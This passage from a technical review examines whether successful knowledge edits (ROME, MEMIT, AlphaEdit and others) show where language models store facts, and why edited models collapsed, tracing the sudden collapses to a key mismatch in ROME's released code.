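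This is plausible because layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the vector that an edit adds at layer 6 is still there when later layers read it. ROME optimizes that vector with all the other layers in place, so it can override what they contribute about the old fact, whether they come before or after the edit. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that only some happen to. They would find this surprising, because arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers damages it badly. (Meng and colleagues had relied on evidence that reordering layers does little harm.)

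The best layers for writing a fact may also depend on the method. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B sets of facts by training small added matrices in one quarter of its layers at a time. Late layers worked best and early layers did poorly, whereas the traces of the same model in *Moir* peaked at layer 4 of 32.

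### A pathway the model does not normally use

The second inference, from editing to storage, needs an edit to fail in layers that don't hold the fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain why it might succeed there. They begin with a tiny network that has three hidden units and copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

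The third unit carries the input's effect to the output. The first unit also varies with the input, but it is disconnected because its outgoing weight is zero. The second unit could change the output, but it is dormant, meaning it is always zero.

We can run the network on $x=1$ and replace the component of its hidden state along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, a direction that mixes the first two units, with the component from a run on $x=5$. The hidden state changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output from 1 to 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the third unit still holds 1. The difference between the inputs comes from the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, and affects the output through the second, which is normally dormant.

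An MLP module has many disconnected directions because its second matrix $W$ maps a long vector to a shorter one. In GPT-2 small, $W$ maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so it sends at least 2,304 independent directions to zero. Activations along those directions can still differ between subjects, and an edit can use those differences. A ROME edit has the form $W' = W + ab^T$, which adds $(b^Tx)\,a$ to the module's output for an input $x$. For the edit to work, $b^Tx$ has to be much larger for the subject than for other inputs, and adding $a$ has to make the new answer more likely. Both conditions can hold even if the module had no part in recalling the old fact.

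Makelov and colleagues tested whether real ROME edits resemble this. They approximated each edit by a change to the activations along a single direction $d$, which they split into a part $d_0$ that $W$ sends to zero and a remainder $d_1$:

$$x \mapsto x - (d^Tx)\,d, \qquad \text{change in output} = -(d_0^Tx + d_1^Tx)\,Wd_1$$

So $d_0$ can only help recognize the subject, and $d_1$ has to produce the new output. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the approximation closely matched ROME's rewrite scores, the direction ROME used to recognize the subject, and how much ROME disturbed the module's other outputs. Removing $d_0$ as a control dropped every rewrite score below 0.001, so the approximate edits depended almost entirely on information that $W$ normally discards.

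Those layers are above the region where tracing and editing had peaked in GPT-2 XL, around layers 15 to 18. The result explains well why ROME also works outside that region, but it is less direct evidence about edits inside it. Makelov and colleagues also didn't check whether their approximate edits carried over to paraphrases. They don't object to an edit that opens a new pathway, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but they think it is a mistake to conclude from the edit's success that the layer stored the fact.

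### An objection to the control

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the same control would reject a pathway that the model uses. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the signal, and overwriting it with the value from $x=5$ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But if we remove the part of the direction $(0,0,1)$ that the output weights cancel out, and overwrite only along the rest, the output rises only to 1.8. Losing most of the effect therefore doesn't prove that the pathway was dormant.

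This is a good objection to treating the 0.001 result as proof that ROME uses an abnormal route. But a successful edit still doesn't show that the fact is stored where the edit was made, unless there is some reason to think an edit would fail where the fact is absent.

Other experiments by Makelov and colleagues suggest that a successful edit often wouldn't show where a fact is stored. In GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing the right name after "John gave a book to", they found a direction that changed the model's behaviour even when they had replaced the MLP module's weights with random numbers, which can't have stored anything from training. In GPT-2 XL, they took pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and found single directions in the MLP activations that switched the model from one answer to the other, even though swapping the whole MLP activation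 had almost no effect.

Wu and colleagues reply that each of these directions was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it probably wouldn't work for others. That is a fair objection to using the directions to explain how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. But ROME also fits each edit to a single fact. If it is this easy to find an intervention that works for one fact, the success of a direction or a ROME edit on one fact is weak evidence about where that fact is stored.

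### Random attention heads

A more direct test would compare an edit at the chosen place with equally good edits elsewhere. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, a post on the ICLR conference's 2025 blog track, reports such a comparison for truthfulness, which is a general behaviour rather than a stored fact. The model was Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An existing method selects the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones and adds a fixed vector to each head's output.

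The fixed vectors made answers more truthful at the selected heads, and often did almost nothing at 16 random heads. The researchers then replaced the fixed vectors with edits optimized by training the model to prefer truthful answers. With these edits, the selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but 16 random heads often did just as well. The researchers also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and each of five was enough on its own. None of the five had distinguished true from false answers especially well.

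The selected heads' original advantage thus came largely from a weak editing method. Location still mattered somewhat, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short and the selected heads still did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But anyone who had tried only the selected heads would have seen a nearly perfect edit and drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Where location did matter

Tracing effects sometimes match where edits succeed. Park and Jo applied MEMIT to four-layer windows in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, and compared each window's editing success with its tracing effect. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect faded after the early-to-middle layers, but edits to later layers still worked, much as they did in GPT-J.

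The 0.98 doesn't contradict the GPT-J result, because it compares averages over many facts. Tracing can sometimes suggest a good range of layers for a whole model, which makes it more useful in practice than the fact-by-fact correlations imply. Park and Jo still chose their edit layers by trying them out. In a smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, the tracing effect peaked at the first subject token, but 91% of edits succeeded at the last subject token, compared with 62% at the first.

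In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case for localization, though not for causal tracing. They found that edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than training the whole model. They instead edited only the MLP modules that look up a fact and add it to the subject's representation, not the later parts that turn this information into an answer.

One of their datasets pairs athletes with sports. To find the lookup modules for this dataset, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. For CounterFact, they first identified the parts that write the answer directly, and then the MLP modules that contribute most through those parts. They fine-tuned only the chosen components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the results with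 fine-tuning components chosen by causal tracing or at random.

Guo and colleagues edited models to give selected athletes new sports. Only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other localized edits by more than 40%. They then retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the components chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten sports, compared with about 20% for models with lookup edits. The classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited at the causal-tracing components.

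The advantage wasn't universal, since most choices of component did about equally well when the edit moved every athlete in one sport to golf. The relearning result comes from the athlete task alone because, on CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing regardless of where the edit was made.

Even so, these tests are better evidence about storage than a rewrite score, which can be perfect while the old fact is still in the model. Editing the lookup modules removed more of the old fact, as we would expect if those modules supply it. They also closely resemble the modules Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022. So Guo and colleagues support that part of the original account but reject causal tracing as the way to choose what to edit.

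## Why models collapsed after ROME edits

A single ROME edit can destroy a model's general abilities at once. Such an edit is called a disabling edit. The abilities can also fade over hundreds or thousands of edits to the same model. A coding error caused the sudden loss but not the gradual one.

### One edit that breaks the model

Meng and colleagues designed ROME to change one fact at a time. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) instead tried sequential editing, making each edit to the already edited model. They wrote four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and repeatedly tested the models on four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

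At first ROME added almost every new fact successfully, while the model's accuracy on neighboring facts and earlier edits slowly declined. Then the model collapsed, after about 100 edits in some runs and nearly 1,000 in others. It lost almost all its earlier edits and failed the language tasks, and ROME could no longer reliably add new facts.

A single edit could break the model, although the collapse had looked like accumulated damage. When the researchers took the edit that had triggered the collapse and made it first in a fresh copy, that copy broke too. On average, such edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did, which the paper's text rounds up to three orders of magnitude. Gupta and colleagues concluded that disabling edits were "a fundamental limitation of ROME". MEMIT also broke down eventually, but the edit that triggered its breakdown did no such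 harm when made first.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found the same problem independently. They made single edits from CounterFact to fresh copies of three models and measured each copy's perplexity, which is high when a model predicts ordinary text badly. Perplexity rose above 1,000 after 77 of the edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama2-7b. These edits involved 107 different facts. In the worst GPT-J case, perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391, and the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero. By contrast, writing 107 ordinary facts into Llama2-7b one after another barely changed its perplexity.

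Fewer than 0.4% of CounterFact's records caused a collapse in any one model, so average scores hid the collapses. Checking unrelated facts didn't reliably reveal them either. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of Apple's product Motion to Microsoft. It raised perplexity to 6,275, yet the model got a perfect score on the standard test of whether unrelated answers had changed.

### Two keys in one formula

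Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found nothing in ROME's objective that would explain such large updates. They then checked the released code and found that it didn't implement the published formula. The formula calls for one key $k$, averaged over random prefixes, but in some places the code used the key from the plain prompt, $k_{\text{plain}}$, instead:

$$W' - W = \frac{(v - Wk_{\text{plain}})\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{k^T C^{-1} k_{\text{plain}}}$$

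The denominator is always positive when the same key appears on both sides, and it is small only if that key is small or lies along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. If the two keys differ, the denominator can be close to zero even when neither key meets those conditions, and dividing by it then produces a very large update.

The two-dimensional example from earlier, in which $W$ is the identity and the edit should return $(0,1)$, shows the effect. Suppose the averaged key is $(1,0)$, as before, but the plain key is $(1,1.9)$. The denominator falls from 0.667 to 0.033, and the update changes as follows:

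$$\begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0.5\\ 1 & -0.5\end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix}-20 & 10\\ -18 & 9\end{pmatrix}$$

The largest entry grows from 1 to 20. The edited matrix still sends the plain key exactly to $(0,1)$, so the edit would pass a test on the original prompt. But the matrix now sends $(0,1)$ to $(10,10)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(-9,-8)$, ruining the outputs for other inputs.

*Rebuilding ROME* tests two repairs. One uses the averaged key throughout, as intended in the 2022 paper, and the other uses the plain key throughout. The table shows results on GPT-J for 5,000 CounterFact facts. The first column comes from making each edit to a fresh copy of the model, and the others come from making all 5,000 edits to one model.

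| Key in the formula | Overall, separate edits | Overall, sequential | Efficacy, sequential | Paraphrase, sequential | Neighborhood, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (original code) | 89.3 | 57.5 | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| Averaged throughout | 92.2 | 80.2 | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| Plain throughout | 91.4 | 75.6 | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

Because these scores compare two answers, a model producing noise should get about 50. With the original code, scores ended up close to that. Both repairs kept the new facts in place, but neighborhood scores were still poor.

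For separate edits, the error made little difference on average. On GPT-2 XL, the model behind most of the 2022 results, the overall score was 89.4 with the original code and 89.2 with the averaged key throughout, so ROME's published success didn't depend on the mistake.

### Why so few facts triggered it

The code mixed the two keys in every edit, but only a few edits seriously damaged the model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same mismatch and attributed the collapses to a very small denominator. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the facts that caused collapse and 9.60 for normal facts. In GPT-J, the averages were 0.04 and 12.78.

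In these two models, nearly all the edits that caused collapse had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt, as in an edit naming IBM as the creator of Minecraft. The first token has no earlier token to attend to, and both models represent it very differently from later tokens. Adding random text before the prompt moves the subject out of first position, so the averaged key ends up far from the key computed without added text.

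To check this, the researchers looked at first tokens in normal prompts, which had the same unusual representations. They also put text in front of the collapsing prompts, which made their keys look normal. Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b avoid this problem because their tokenizers insert a special token at the start, but they collapsed too when the researchers removed it. The 21 facts that did collapse Llama2-7b had subjects ending in a period, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and those collapses remain unexplained.

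Using the averaged key throughout stopped the collapses, but the edits that had caused them then succeeded only 5% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama2-7b. This is because the plain prompt hardly activates the edit. In the toy example, the correct update for $(1,0)$ moves the output for $(1,1.9)$ only from $(1,1.9)$ to $(0.95,1.95)$, a twentieth of the intended change.

Yang and colleagues therefore also put random text in front of the prompt at test time. Success rose to 100% in both GPT models and 91% in Llama2-7b, though at most a third of the edits carried over to paraphrases. Having to add text to a user's question is awkward for an editing tool. Using the plain key throughout avoids this, but it gave somewhat lower paraphrase scores on GPT-2 XL in the *Rebuilding ROME* tests.

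### The gradual decline

Repaired ROME still degrades a model over many edits. In *Rebuilding ROME*, updates grew larger over long runs, and performance on language tasks slipped. Even a correct ROME update slightly shifts the outputs for other keys, and these shifts can build up over thousands of edits.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent the shifts. Keys from ordinary text mostly use certain directions, and AlphaEdit restricts each update $\Delta$ to the remaining ones with a projection matrix $P$. If the columns of $K_0$ are the ordinary keys, then

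$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and their outputs stay the same. An extra term protects earlier edits. Real keys leave hardly any direction completely unused, so AlphaEdit also treats rarely used directions as free, which makes the protection approximate. (In the toy example the three ordinary keys use both dimensions, so AlphaEdit couldn't make any edit.)

After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9%, compared with 64.4% for ROME. The comparison may be unfair to ROME, at least on GPT-J. ROME scored 57.5% on that model, but the repaired version had still scored 97.9% after 5,000 edits, so Fang and colleagues probably used the faulty code.

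Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main editing scores at 2,000 edits but found that it stops protecting models as edits accumulate. By 5,000 edits, efficacy had fallen to about 49% on all four models they tested. By 10,000, Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1. GPT-J's efficacy recovered to 98%, but they couldn't tell whether the recovery was real. AlphaEdit also worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose layers are built differently.

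One likely cause of the decline is that the edited layers become too influential. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100. The edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit. With MEMIT, the five edited layers' MLP outputs came to account for 85% of the combined size of all the attention and MLP outputs. The researchers call this "importance hacking" because the edited layers outweigh the rest of the model, which makes it more likely to produce the new facts but obscures information needed for other tasks.

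They also found that editing makes the model too confident in the new answers. Unedited Llama3-8B gave its correct answers an average probability of 0.49, but EMMET, a version of ROME that edits facts in batches, pushed the probability of new answers to 0.99. Their own method, ENCORE, stops optimizing once the new answer is the most probable one and penalizes large changes to the weights. After 10,000 edits, the overall scores on Llama3-8B were 50.1 for MEMIT, 61.9 for AlphaEdit, 66.0 for EMMET and 73.7 for ENCORE. ENCORE also preserved the model's performance on other tasks. Adding only the weight penalty to MEMIT raised its score to 71.9, which is good evidence that the growth of the weights causes much of the damage. The penalty helped AlphaEdit and EMMET less.

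Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain why some editors let the weights grow faster than others. ROME and the original MEMIT ignore earlier edits, so every edit can add a similar amount and the total can grow in proportion to the number of edits, $t$. When an editor also protects earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, update number $t$ shrinks roughly as $1/t$, and the total can grow only as $\log t$. Liu and colleagues instead compute the weights that one joint edit of all the facts so far would have produced. Leaving out the constants that balance old facts against new ones, this is

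$$W_t = W_0 + \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i k_i^T\Big)\Big(K_0K_0^T + \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

where $r_i$ is the change that fact $i$ needs in the original matrix's output. Both sums grow at about the same rate, so the total change stays bounded. These are worst-case limits, and they assume that the keys and required changes don't themselves grow, which can fail as a model nears collapse.

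Liu and colleagues used the method to make 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, one at a time, and 91.3% of the new facts were still in place at the end. Accuracy on MMLU was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. But only 49.0% of the edits worked on paraphrases, and by their measure the model preserved just 8.8% of its answers to unrelated CounterFact prompts. Scores on general tasks can therefore stay stable while edits do a lot of damage to individual facts.

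Other researchers propose different causes. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that several durable editors rescale each update using running statistics from earlier updates, and that removing this step causes immediate collapse. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to always editing the same layers, so it chooses layers separately for each edit. *MEMOIR* (2025) leaves the original weights unchanged and writes edits sparsely into an added memory module. The paper tests this method with 15,000 single edits.

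*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits LongCat-Flash-Lite, a newer kind of model with a separate, built-in memory. The model looks up a learned vector for each short sequence of tokens in its input, and EngramEdit changes only those vectors. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 99.5%, the paraphrase score was 97.0%, and the score on unrelated facts was 85.2%, close to the unedited model's 86.8%. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. These results aren't directly comparable with those for ROME, which edits models without such a memory.

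### Collapse and the storage claim

In the GPT models, whether an edit caused a sudden collapse depended on whether the subject was the first token. ROME could edit the same layer safely once its formula used one key, which rules out the explanation that ROME was overwriting a layer that did much more than store facts.

However, the collapses weaken the argument from successful edits. A disabling edit can pass the test on its own prompt even when the model can no longer recall anything else, so passing the test is compatible with almost any state of the other weights.

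The first-token cases also complicate the idea that a module looks up a subject by its key. GPT-2 XL has two very different keys for "Minecraft", depending on whether any text comes before it. If the model correctly names the game's creator in both cases, either the module returns suitable information for both keys or the model can recall the fact some other way. Editing a single key can't show which is true.

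The gradual decline is more relevant to the storage claim, because importance hacking suggests that many edits succeed by overpowering the old fact rather than replacing it. But the growth in weights is weak evidence for this by itself, since thousands of unrelated changes to a matrix would tend to increase its weights even if each one cleanly replaced a stored fact.
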